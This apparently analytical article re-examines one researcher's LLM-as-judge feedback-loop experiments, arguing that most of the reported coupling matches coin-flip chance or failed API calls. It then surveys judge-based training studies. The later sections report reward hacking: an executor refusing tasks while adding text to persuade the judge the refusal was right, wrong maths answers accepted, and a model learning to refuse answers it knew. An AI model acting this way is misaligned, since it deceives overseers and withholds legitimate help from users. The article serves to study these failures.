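4. Start from w(V) and train on text tasks. The result is w(V→T).

The coupling coefficient γ compares the weights after the third or fourth phase with those from training on the second type of task alone. For the step from text to visual tasks, it is

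γ(T→V) = ‖w(T→V) − w(V)‖ ÷ ‖w(V)‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A γ of 0 means the earlier text training left no trace. Liu treats values of about 0.5 and above as substantial.

In a simplified example, an agent has three strategies. Visual training alone gives them weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but training on text first leads to weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The differences are −0.4, 0.4 and 0, which form a vector of length 0.57. The reference weights have a length of 0.66, so γ is about 0.85.

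In the one run of this experiment with GPT-4o, γ was 0.832 from text to visual tasks and 0.847 from visual to text. Training on text alone made "synthesis" the leading strategy, and training on visual tasks alone made it "step by step". After 30 rounds on the other type of task, each agent still had its original leading strategy. The leading strategies on text and visual tasks were therefore the reverse of those produced by training on each alone, which Liu calls strategy inversion.

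This part of the result would matter to people who build such agents, because the order of training would determine how an agent answers. But in the same run, "synthesis" won on text under GPT-4o, while in the first run "step by step" was far ahead on both types of task. The same judge can therefore produce different winners in different runs, and Liu notes that later runs did not consistently show the inversion.

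### Repeats with other judges

Liu then repeated the four phases several times with each of five judges. DeepSeek-chat was the executor throughout.

| Judge | Runs | Rounds per phase | γ, text to visual | γ, visual to text | Runs with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 30 | 1.176 | 1.089 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, real images | 10 | 30 | 1.145 | 0.937 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 8 | 30 | 1.059 | 1.008 | 0 |
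| DashScope gui-plus | 10 | 50 | 0.273 | 0.341 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-chat (self-evaluation) | 30 | 30 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 29 |

Under GPT-4o, γ averaged about 1.1, and individual runs from text to visual tasks ranged from 0.74 to 1.74. These eight runs did not reproduce the small difference between the two directions seen in the first, single run. They are better evidence than that run, although a repeat in June with the same settings gave zero every time.

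When DeepSeek-chat judged itself, γ was exactly zero in 29 of 30 runs, which is surprising for a procedure that draws strategies at random. The averages in the table come entirely from the remaining run, which had values of 0.996 and 0.683. Liu describes self-evaluation as nearly immune to coupling.

γ can be near zero even when the judge has a strong preference, if the agent always ends up with the same favourite strategy. DashScope's gui-plus, a model from Alibaba's cloud service, also produced mostly zeros, and Liu gives the opposite explanation for those. He thinks 50 rounds were enough for one strategy to take over in every phase. Counting the DeepSeek zeros as immunity would also require knowing that the weights stayed spread out.

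Liu also tested whether the design itself creates the coupling. With Qwen3.7-max as the judge and "step by step" removed from the candidates, γ still averaged 1.038 and 1.077 over ten runs. So the baseline's inclusion among the candidates cannot be the only cause of the coupling.

He also had agents train twice on the same type of task. He measured the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives the distance between two sets of probabilities, from 0 (identical) to about 0.69. It was 0.049 for text followed by text and 0.119 for visual tasks followed by visual tasks. In the Qwen3.7-max runs, where the type of task changed, it was 0.208 and 0.219. On visual tasks, longer training alone can therefore produce more than half of a shift that size.

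### Liu's three explanations

Liu suggests three reasons for the strong concentration under GPT-4o, and says that more than one may apply.

Liu first points to GPT-4o's training. OpenAI tuned the model with human ratings, and Liu argues that the raters consistently preferred structured, step-by-step answers. GPT-4o would then favor the same style as a judge. This explanation fits the 48.4% for "step by step" but fits less well with the run in which "synthesis" won on text. It also has to explain why DeepSeek-chat would prefer structure less strongly as a judge. Liu proposes comparing tuned judges with versions of the same models without this tuning, which would test the idea directly.

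The second explanation is that, as Liu expects, a model is more tolerant when judging its own answers, so GPT-4o would be less tolerant of DeepSeek's answers than DeepSeek is. He calls this self-preference, but DeepSeek-chat wrote both answers in every pair in the self-evaluation runs, so self-preference would not favor either one. His explanation requires a separate tendency for a judge to be less particular about style when the text is its own. That is possible, but none of his experiments measures it.

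Liu's third suggestion is that visual tasks are more subjective. A judge has to rely on taste to compare two accounts of what makes a painting balanced, whereas it can check a sum. This could explain why the PCI was 8.6% higher on visual tasks than on text tasks, but not much of the difference between the judges, because the PCI on text tasks alone was still 2.9 times the self-evaluation figure.

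Liu states that his design shows an association between using GPT-4o as judge and a high PCI but does not isolate the cause. His abstract goes further and names cross-model evaluation as the primary risk factor for preference drift, and he recommends that developers use self-evaluation or several judges together. He also warns that self-evaluation may merely look stable while the quality of the judging suffers, which is a good reason to check the answers before relying on it.

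### Was GPT-4o the stronger model?

At one point, Liu compares his setup to research in which weak models supervise strong ones, with GPT-4o in the weak role. He does not claim that the experiment shows a strong model shifting a weaker one toward its own preferences.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), a follow-up paper from late June, identifies the judge as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the 6 August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Liu accessed it through api2d, a third-party gateway, so the identification is correct only if the gateway sent his requests to that model.

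The executor is harder to identify because DeepSeek repeatedly replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat", a name developers use to call a model through DeepSeek's interface. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the name pointed to DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024, to an updated V3 from March 2025 and to V3.1 from August 2025. Two more versions followed in September 2025, and V3.2 in December. On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the name to V4 Flash in its non-thinking mode, in which the model answers without reasoning at length first, and announced that it would remove the name on 24 July.

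If Liu's calls went to DeepSeek's own interface, the executor in May and June was V4 Flash. His bibliography lists the technical report for DeepSeek-V3, which the model name had stopped referring to the year before. V4 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time (DeepSeek, 2026). Its weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiment with the same executor without using the old name.

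The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines tests of coding, office work, scientific reasoning and factual knowledge into an Intelligence Index. In August 2026, its *DeepSeek V4 Flash (Non-reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* listed an estimated score of 29 for V4 Flash in non-thinking mode. The GPT-4o versions released before and after the August 2024 snapshot scored 7 and 8, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (May '24)* and *GPT-4o (Nov '24)*.

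The two GPT-4o scores date from just before a small revision of the index and the DeepSeek score from just after it, so the exact difference of 21 or 22 points is uncertain, but it is far too large for the revision to explain. The August snapshot is also unlikely to have been much better than the neighbouring versions. On an older version of the index, which gave higher scores, Design for Online's *OpenAI* (2026) lists it at 18.6, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (Nov '24) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the November version 17. On a separate scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* ranks the August snapshot 85th among 165 models.

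On general benchmarks, then, the judge was clearly the weaker model. None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index measures how well a model evaluates answers, so the results don't show whether it was also the worse judge. Both models can presumably explain the water cycle, so the gap may have had little effect on whether the answers in the loop were correct.

The difference in strength between the two judges matters for Liu's conclusion about cross-model evaluation. When he replaced DeepSeek-chat with GPT-4o as the judge, he changed the relation between judge and executor, but he also went from an April 2026 model to a much weaker one from August 2024. A weaker judge may rely more on surface features such as numbered steps, and that alone could produce a higher PCI.

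Testing GPT-4o as the judge of its own answers, and V4 Flash as the judge of GPT-4o's, would help separate these explanations. If the cause is the relation between the models, the weights should stay fairly even when GPT-4o judges itself and concentrate when V4 Flash judges GPT-4o. If the cause is GPT-4o itself, the weights should concentrate when it judges any model's answers, including its own.

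## Do the GPT-4o and DeepSeek results hold up?

Most of the GPT-4o and DeepSeek results don't hold up. "Step by step" can't have reached 48.4% under the update rule in Liu's first paper, and the γ values he calls strong coupling are about what random verdicts would produce. He attributes one run with no coupling to immunity and another to a silent change in GPT-4o, but these look more like runs in which the program never received the judge's verdicts. The high PCI of the first run is harder to dismiss, but it comes from only 16 rounds.

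### Two versions of the update rule

Every strategy starts with a weight of 0.091. The rule in Liu's first paper multiplies that weight by 1.08, which raises it by only 0.007, while the similar-sounding rule in his July protocol paper adds 0.08, which nearly doubles it.

| | Multiplying | Adding | Liu's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight after one win | 9.7% | 15.8% | |
| Weight after one loss | 8.8% | 5.3% | |
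| Highest possible weight after 16 rounds | 25.5% | 73.5% | 48.4% |
| Lowest possible weight after 16 rounds | 4.9% | about 0.1% | 1.0% |
| PCI with a coin-flip judge, 16 rounds | about 0.08 | about 0.75 | 0.716 |

A strategy gets the highest possible weight if it is drawn in all 16 rounds and wins every time. Under the multiplying rule, its weight would grow to 1.08¹⁶ = 3.43 times its starting value before rescaling, which gives it 3.43 ÷ (3.43 + 10) = 25.5% of the total and a PCI of 0.57. The published figures are higher, at 48.4% and 1.464. The multiplying rule can't produce the low weights either, since a strategy that lost all 16 rounds would still have 4.9%, but six of the eleven finished between 1.0% and 3.4%. Under the adding rule, eight straight wins are enough for 51%.

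The program therefore almost certainly added to and subtracted from the weights, and the formula in the first paper is wrong. Liu's other papers don't resolve this. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, 2026) gives the multiplying formula but later describes updates of ±0.08 and ±0.04. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) gives a third version, which raises the winner's weight and lowers the loser's in the same round and sets the minimum weight at 0.01 instead of 0.001.

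A wrong formula doesn't invalidate the experiment, but the adding rule makes the weights far more volatile. After one lucky win, the program draws a strategy 16% of the time instead of 9%, so chance influences the outcome much more than it would under the first paper's formula.

### What "step by step" was competing against

"Step by step" is also the baseline, so the program compares it with itself whenever it is drawn. Its weight can rise if it wins one of these comparisons, or if another strategy loses and the rescaling redistributes the lost weight.

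The "step by step" strategy couldn't have reached 48.4% through other strategies' losses alone. Even if it won three times at the start and other strategies then lost all 13 remaining rounds, it would finish at 47.3%. It must also have won at least four comparisons against itself. Both answers in those comparisons followed the same instruction, so the wins aren't evidence that GPT-4o prefers steps.

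The published weights allow a rough reconstruction of the run. If the 16 rounds produced nine wins and seven losses, a strategy the program never drew would end at 6.05%, close to the 6.0% at which three strategies tied. The other weights then roughly fit seven wins for "step by step", two for "evidence_cite", and seven losses among the six strategies at the bottom. These counts are inferred from rounded figures, and the match isn't exact.

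In this reconstruction, GPT-4o compared two different instructions only nine times and chose the baseline in seven of them. If each choice were a coin flip, the baseline would win at least seven times about 9% of the time. The program also never drew "aesthetic_frame", one of the three visual strategies that Liu says the judge nearly eliminated. That strategy's weight fell from 9.1% to 6.0% only because other strategies gained weight.

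If each result were a coin flip, "step by step" would win seven in a row against itself only once in 128 tries. The judge prompt in the protocol paper suggests an explanation. It labels each answer with its strategy's name and always puts the drawn strategy first, as A. When both labels read "step_by_step" and the openings look alike, a judge that settles ties by picking A always picks the drawn answer.

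However, according to the first paper, the two answers alternated between first and second place. Liu argues that position bias therefore can't explain the concentration, because it would leave the weights uniform. This doesn't follow. If a judge always picked A, the drawn strategy would win every other round, much like a coin flip, and Liu's coin-flip judge produced a PCI of 0.716. If the program used the printed prompt instead, a judge that always picked A would give a PCI of about 0.92.

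The names in the prompt cause a separate problem. A judge may favor the label "step_by_step" or "creative_leap" regardless of the answer attached to it. An experimenter could test this by swapping the names and leaving the answers as they are.

### Did GPT-4o just prefer longer answers?

In the late-June audit, Liu checked whether the weights followed answer length. He collected 60 answers, covering ten tasks under each of six strategies. The rank correlation between a strategy's average length and its weight was about 0.89, above the warning threshold of 0.7 he had set in advance. Across the 60 individual answers the correlation was only 0.219, from which he concluded that length isn't a strong explanation.

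The second figure is less reassuring than it seems. All ten answers under each strategy share one weight, so the 60 answers supply only six weights. Lengths also vary widely within a strategy, from 45 to 2,509 characters for "step by step", which lowers the correlation whether or not GPT-4o favors longer answers. A direct test would check whether the longer answer won each comparison. If the judge saw only 300 characters of each answer, the excerpts usually didn't show which was longer.

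A more basic question is whether the strategies change the answers much at all. Liu measured how many words pairs of the same 60 answers had in common, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.066 within a strategy and 0.061 across strategies. He concludes that the task determines most of the content and that GPT-4o was reacting to format and style, which is a narrower claim than saying it prefers one way of reasoning over another.

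### How much coupling does a coin produce?

Liu simulated a coin-flip judge as a baseline for the PCI but gave none for γ. The calculation below derives an approximate one from the adding rule. It ignores the minimum weight, although that minimum slightly reduces concentration.

Let S be the sum of the squared weights. It is 1/11 when all 11 weights are equal and 1 when one strategy has everything, and it determines the PCI:

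PCI = √(11 × S − 1)

Suppose the drawn strategy has weight w and the verdict changes it by d, which is 0.08 for a win and −0.04 for a loss. After rescaling, the sum of squares is

new S = (S + 2dw + d²) ÷ (1 + d)²

The program draws each strategy with a probability equal to its weight, so the average value of w is S itself. Putting S in place of w shows that the distance from full concentration, 1 − S, shrinks on average by a factor of (1 + 2d) ÷ (1 + d)² per round. That is 0.9945 for a win and 0.9983 for a loss. A coin-flip judge produces both equally often, so after t rounds

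S(t) = 1 − (10/11) × 0.99639ᵗ

After 16 rounds, S is 0.142 and the PCI is about 0.75. Liu's simulation gave 0.716. A small gap in this direction is expected, because averaging squares before taking the root gives a slightly higher result than averaging many separate PCIs. The agreement is further evidence that his program used the adding rule.

For γ, the calculation compares an agent that has had 60 rounds, 30 on each type of task, with a separate agent that has had only the last 30. Under a coin-flip judge, the two agents share a favourite strategy only by luck. If the corresponding weights are multiplied together and added up, the expected total is 1/11. The expected squared distance between the two agents' weights is therefore

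S(60) + S(30) − 2/11 = 0.268 + 0.184 − 0.182 = 0.270

Dividing by S(30), the squared length of the reference weights, gives 1.47, and the square root is about 1.2.

Random verdicts therefore produce a γ of about 1.2, and Liu treats anything above 0.5 as substantial. GPT-4o's eight runs in May averaged 1.18 in one direction and 1.09 in the other, and the first average has a standard error of about 0.13, based on the spread of the runs. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.7-plus averaged between 0.94 and 1.15. None of these results differs clearly from random verdicts, so none is evidence that a preference transferred from one type of task to the other.

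These results also don't prove that the judges were guessing, because γ alone can't distinguish chance from firm preferences. A judge with a firm preference for one strategy would lead both agents to favour it, producing a low γ, while a judge with firm but different preferences on text and visual tasks could produce a high one.

### Liu's controls

Liu has several replies to the objection that the design itself creates the coupling, but they have to be compared with the same coin-flip baseline. In the runs without "step by step" among the candidates, γ still averaged 1.04 and 1.08, but a coin-flip judge choosing among the ten remaining strategies would give about 1.2.

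His controls with a single type of task look stronger at first. Measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the weights shifted about a quarter as much for text, and just over half as much for visual tasks, as they did when the type of task changed. However, if the controls follow the formula for γ, they compare an agent after 30 rounds with the same agent after 60, while the main experiment compares two agents that trained separately. Coin flips don't favour any strategy on average, so an agent's weights stay centred on where they were. The expected squared distance for a continued run is

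S(60) − S(30) = 0.268 − 0.184 = 0.084

That is about a third of the 0.270 expected for separate agents. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so chance alone would produce a gap of about the size Liu found even if task type made no difference. A fair control would compare an agent trained on visual tasks for 60 rounds with a separate agent trained on them for 30.

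Liu also tried equal steps, with wins and losses both worth 0.06. Five GPT-4o runs on 27 June then averaged 1.01 and 1.11, compared with 1.25 and 0.95 under the usual steps. Liu concludes that the coupling doesn't depend on the asymmetry between wins and losses. Coin flips would lead to the same conclusion, because 1 − S shrinks at almost the same rate under both settings.

*Calibrating the Evaluator* tests a way to reduce the coupling. The judge gives a probability c that answer A is better, instead of a letter, and the weight changes by 0.08 × (2c − 1). A c of 0.5 leaves the weight unchanged, and a c of 1 counts as a full win. Over five runs, γ fell from 0.92 to 0.74 in one direction and from 1.58 to 0.81 in the other. Liu suggests that the remaining 0.8 may be the judge's "true coupling floor", the least distortion possible without replacing it.

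Smaller steps reduce γ whatever the judge's verdicts are. The judge's probabilities averaged 0.64 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.14. If they had that spread but were unrelated to the strategies, the same calculation would give a γ between 0.7 and 0.8. The supposed floor is therefore close to what chance produces with smaller steps. Reducing the effect of uncertain verdicts may still be sensible, because it keeps the agent from settling on a strategy by luck.

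It is also unclear which models were used. The setup description lists GPT-4o as the judge and DeepSeek-chat as the executor, while the results list GLM5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the results are labelled correctly, they extend the experiment to a new pair of models. They don't strengthen the case for coupling, because this pair has no coin-flip baseline either. Three earlier runs in which Liu tried other executors don't strengthen it, for the same reason.

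### Runs with exactly zero coupling

If random verdicts give a γ of about 1.2, the runs with a γ of zero are the strange ones. The table lists the completed batches with such runs, along with GPT-4o's May runs for comparison. The last column is each batch's total divided by its number of non-zero runs, assuming that a zero run was zero in both directions.

| Judge | Runs | Runs with γ = 0 | Average γ of the other runs |
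|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May | 8 | 0 | 1.18 and 1.09 |
| DashScope, 30 rounds | 10 | 1 | 1.20 and 1.19 |
| DashScope gui-plus, 50 rounds | 10 | 7 | 0.91 and 1.14 |
| Qwen-plus | 30 | 25 | 1.12 and 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-chat (self-evaluation) | 30 | 29 | 1.00 and 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, June | 8 | 8 | none |
| GPT-4o, June, equal steps | 8 | 8 | none |

For every judge with both kinds of run, γ was either exactly zero or, on average, close to the coin-flip value. A judge whose preferences were merely weaker would produce a range of values in between.

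For γ to be exactly zero, two agents with different training must end with identical weights. Neither a strong preference nor complete indifference produces identical weights. Even if one strategy wins every round for both agents, the most extreme case, γ is about 0.09 after 30 and 60 rounds, and about 0.01 with 50 rounds per phase. Liu attributes the gui-plus result to one strategy taking over in every phase, but that would produce very small values rather than zeros.

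The simplest explanation is that the program never updated the weights. It may skip the update when a call to the judge fails or the reply contains no readable A or B. If it skipped every update, all 11 weights would stay at 9.09% through all four phases, and γ, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the PCI would all be exactly zero. This is an inference that depends on how the program handles missing verdicts, since counting them as losses would still move the weights.

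Two details support this explanation. In a separate test, Liu excluded a GPT-4o result with a PCI of 0.0 and an accuracy of 0.0 as a data artefact. A single win raises the PCI to 0.23, so a PCI of zero means no verdict had any effect. In the first paper, Liu also mentions that a batch with a Qwen judge stopped after seven runs because the account was in arrears. Two of those runs showed no coupling, so calls may have been failing before the batch stopped.

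Liu has a different explanation for the zeros in self-evaluation. He suspects a floor effect, where DeepSeek-chat can't tell good answers from bad ones and so develops no preferences to carry over. But a judge that can't tell answers apart still has to reply with A or B, and arbitrary replies would move the weights as much as coin flips do. Liu's later measurement confirms that the weights can move. The PCI averaged 0.741 in ten self-evaluation runs of 16 rounds, almost the same as with the coin-flip judge. Agents whose weights drift that much wouldn't end up with identical weights in as many as 29 of 30 runs.

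Liu's evidence for the floor effect is also weak. He compared how often each strategy won with how often its answers were correct, found an average gap of 0.31, and concluded that DeepSeek's preferences were badly calibrated. But the two rates measure different things. DeepSeek-chat got 93% of the checkable questions right, and two equally good strategies would each win about half of their comparisons, so even a perfect judge could show a gap of about 0.4.

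Liu also points out that smaller batches tended to show coupling and larger ones tended not to, and he suggests that such measurements may depend on sample size in general. If the runs are independent, the number of runs in a batch can't affect any one run. But a larger batch makes more calls, so it is more likely to hit a usage limit or use up the account's credit.

### What happened to GPT-4o in June?

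The audit's main claim is that GPT-4o changed. All eight runs showed coupling in May, but when Liu repeated them in June with the same settings, snapshot name and gateway (api2d), he measured zero coupling in all eight. He calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation and concludes that measurements with proprietary judges can go out of date within weeks.

He supports this with a permutation test (p < 0.0001) and an effect size of 4.37. Both confirm that the two batches differ, which is obvious from the eight zeros, but neither explains why. An update that gave GPT-4o new preferences, or removed its old ones, would still leave it choosing between A and B, and the weights would still change. The update could produce zeros only if it also made GPT-4o give replies the program couldn't read.

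The coupling returned on 27 June, when Liu ran the same snapshot through another gateway, DMXAPI, and all ten runs were non-zero. He took this as proof that the earlier zeros with equal steps came from "version drift". But if OpenAI had changed the snapshot, the second gateway should have served the changed version too, unless OpenAI had reversed the change by then. A fault at api2d, or in the connection to it, explains the order of events more easily. The audit is also inconsistent. One passage describes the DMXAPI runs as a completed replication on the official API, but another states that nobody attempted one.

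GPT-4o was apparently still available in June 2026. OpenAI announces retirements in advance, and a thread on its community forum gives 14 January 2027 as the model's shutdown date. Models stop accepting requests once OpenAI shuts them down.

Gateways can also send requests to a different model than the customer paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found widespread substitution among the unofficial resellers it audited. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and deliberate misrepresentation as possible causes. Neither finding shows that api2d substituted models. Substitution explains the June zeros only if the program couldn't read the substitute's replies, because a substitute that answered with A or B would have produced ordinary γ values.

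The raw replies would settle most of this, because they would show whether the judge answered at all. The final weights would also help, because if all 11 are still 9.09%, no verdict changed them. Liu stored the weights for the June batch, since he reports Jensen–Shannon divergences for it and does so only where he stored the weights.

### The 16-round run against chance

Only the first run's PCI of 1.464 clearly exceeds the coin-flip baseline, which Liu gives as 0.716 ± 0.012. If the margin is the standard error over 200 simulated runs, single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.17, and this GPT-4o result is more than four standard deviations above the average. The distribution probably has a long upper tail, since early wins lead to more draws, but coin flips would still rarely produce a PCI that high.

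The comparison with self-evaluation is now weaker. Liu's figure of 3.2 comes from dividing 1.464 by 0.461, but dividing by the later average of 0.741 gives about 2. The audit also lists 0.461 as the value of a different index, which averages the PCIs for text and visual tasks and adds the distance between their weights, so it is no longer clear what 0.461 originally measured.

The correctness check's PCI of 0.251 isn't a dependable lower bound either. The check used coin flips for the visual tasks, and eight rounds of coin flips alone would give a higher PCI on average, about 0.53. The difference between 0.251 and 1.464 therefore can't be read as the judge's bias.

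The run is consistent with a modest preference for step-by-step answers and a tendency to pick A when the two answers look alike. It doesn't show that the preference depends on GPT-4o and DeepSeek being different models. Showing that would require GPT-4o to produce a higher PCI than DeepSeek-chat in repeated runs, and Liu has published only this run and the excluded zero.

The mathematics does show that an agent taking such large steps in this kind of loop will settle on a few strategies even if the judge is guessing. After 60 rounds judged by coin flip, the PCI is about 1.4, close to the figure Liu attributes to GPT-4o's preferences. A developer who sees an agent converge on one way of answering therefore can't conclude from this alone that the judge prefers it.

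The first run cost about $0.12, so 30 repeats would cost less than $4. The repeats would need a baseline that isn't among the candidates, answers presented in both orders, no strategy names in the prompt, and a record of every reply. Running the same program with DeepSeek-chat and a coin flip as judges would show whether GPT-4o's PCI is unusual.

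## What else is known about systems that learn from a judge's scores?

Liu's loop changes only the instructions that the executor receives. Developers also use judges' scores to train a model's parameters and to decide which routines an agent keeps. In several 2026 experiments with such systems, executors learned to earn higher scores without giving better answers. The experiments don't settle whether a model that judges itself is safer than one with an outside judge, because none of them compared the two while keeping everything else the same.

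### How a small bias grows

Suppose a judge prefers answers with numbered steps in 55% of comparisons with equally good plain answers. A single test would overstate the win rate of answers with steps by 5 points, and repeating the test would not change the error.

Now suppose an agent keeps a large pool of saved prompts, half of which ask for steps. In each round, the program pairs the prompts at random, has the judge compare the resulting answers, and replaces each losing prompt with a copy of the winner. Only mixed pairs can change the balance, so if x is the share of prompts that ask for steps, then

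new x = x + 0.1 × x × (1 − x)

The share rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round, 73% after 10, 89% after 20 and more than 99% after 50. The share would rise just as much if the steps made the answers slightly worse, as long as the judge still chose those answers 55% of the time.

Waiting for more evidence makes the judge's bias more likely to decide the outcome. If the program compares the two styles until one is 10 wins ahead and then drops the other, the style with steps survives 88% of the time. If it waits for a lead of 20, that rises to 98%, because longer comparisons average out the noise but not the bias.

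*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Reinforcement learning trains a model to give high-scoring answers more often, and the paper defines reward hacking as a rise in average bias during this training.

### Training against one judge and testing with another

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described the problem in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" model to represent true preferences and trained other models to score well with imperfect copies of it. Scores from the copies kept rising during training, while scores from the gold model rose at first and then fell.

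*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this design with current judges. (This Liu is not the Liu of the feedback-loop papers.) The team, from Meta and Yale, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, some with reasoning before scoring and some without. They then trained three executors with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the imitators' scores.

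| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge (α) | Gold judge's scores at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 0.897 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 0.860 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.859 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.893 | High |

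Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore didn't predict which judge was safe to train against. The judge with the highest agreement in the table produced bad executors, and the one with the lowest produced executors that the gold judge scored highly.

But the high scores weren't deserved. When the researchers read about 100 answers by a Llama-3.1-8B executor trained against the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it consistently refused the task and added text to convince the judge that refusing was correct. Rewording the gold judge's instructions to warn it about this tactic didn't work.

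The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. GPT-4.1 gave the executor 89.6% for creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%, and 39.1% on a set of hard prompts. An executor trained against a pairwise judge scored 90.8% and 86.2%, respectively. The gains therefore carried over to another judge, even though a user who asked for an essay would have received a refusal. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show whether the trick would also work on a judge from another developer.

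Problems with checkable answers give a clearer test. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used two small Qwen2.5 models as executors, which solved school maths problems. The judges had to decide whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answer. The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter executor on 200 new problems, before and after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers accepted (%) | Answers actually right (%) |
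|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65 → 93 | 61 → 44 |

The wrong answers looked ordinary. In one that the 7B judge accepted, every step was correct until the last, where the executor added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. When Wang based the reward on the correct answers instead of a judge's scores, this executor's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the training method itself could work. The smaller executor did not reliably improve with either reward.

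Wang also tested whether the problem comes from the gap in ability between judge and executor or from the judge alone. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones accepted fewer new errors (a correlation of −0.69). The ability gap correlated more weakly with new errors (−0.30), and that correlation could easily be zero. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, but a developer has more reason to check the judge's accuracy than to compare the judge's ability with the executor's.

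Little is known about whether such gains carry over to human raters. Liu and colleagues relied on model judges and their own reading of the answers, and Wang relied on correct solutions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a report on loops that improve prompts automatically, describes code that the judge scored 4 out of 5 and a human scored 2. Code that the judge scored 4 contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this error handling as defensive.

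### When a judge's doubt becomes a rule

A judge can also do damage by rejecting correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The models earned 1 point for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama answered correctly. A strict Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused ones right, so it hadn't lost the information.

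To test the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's verdicts at a milder setting and changed only those 12. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when all 12 verdicts were "accept" and 90% when all were "reject". Because nothing else differed between the runs, this is much stronger evidence than Liu's γ that a judge's preference spreads.

Training also exaggerated differences in the judges' rejection rates. An OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training with that judge, Llama refused to answer 89% of the former-state questions it had got right, but only 5% of the present-day ones. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't reveal the loss of former-state answers. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it either, because the judges mostly rejected the same answers.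 With that vote, the two executors still lost 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals.

Human checkers agreed with this study's reference labels on 93% of the items they could settle. The study's result is limited to short factual answers, and Yue and Vance leave open whether it extends to longer writing.

### Bad skills that never fail

Some agents improve by saving routines, called skills, and deleting the ones that keep failing. In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the judge passes failed work. They deliberately added errors to an automatic score that needs no judge, so any change in the agent's behaviour had to come from those errors. The main task was report writing, with code generation as a cross-check.

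The agent still deleted bad skills when the judge made random errors in both directions, but false passes stopped it from doing so once they exceeded a sharp threshold. Collecting more data made no difference.

A simplified deletion rule shows why. Suppose an agent deletes any skill that passes less than half the time, and one skill succeeds in 40% of its tasks. If the judge fails 20% of the successes and passes 20% of the failures, the skill's pass rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%, and the agent still deletes it. If the judge passes every success and 20% of the failures, the pass rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52%, and the agent keeps the skill. With every success passed, the agent keeps the skill once the judge passes about 17% of the failures. Testing the skill on more tasks would only estimate the 52% more precisely.

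In the experiments, the agent's output got worse only where the false passes also kept it from creating enough new skills. Elsewhere the average quality held steady, so monitoring it would not reveal that deletion had stopped. Zhang and colleagues recommend planting known defects in the work before deployment and counting how many the judge passes. This is a sensible check because lenient judges make the error of passing defective work.

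The same researchers propose a remedy in *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their system builds its own quality measure from small programs that each detect one kind of defect. It keeps the combinations of programs that agree best with ten trusted examples. Other trusted examples, which the system never sees, serve as an audit. The agent's skills and the quality measure then develop together.

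On code, database queries and reports, the system achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same agent made with correct answers or the best available scoring criteria. When the team removed the safeguards based on trusted examples, the measure no longer detected anything useful. A few trusted examples therefore provided what no amount of judged data could provide in *The Blind Curator*.

The report-writing result warrants more caution. The agent learned to exploit the scoring criteria, and the team discovered this only through an independent judge. After the team added a detector for the problem, a judge with information about the task preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of decided pairs. That figure excludes undecided pairs and measures another judge's preferences, not whether the reports were correct.

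### Liu's networks and weighted verdicts

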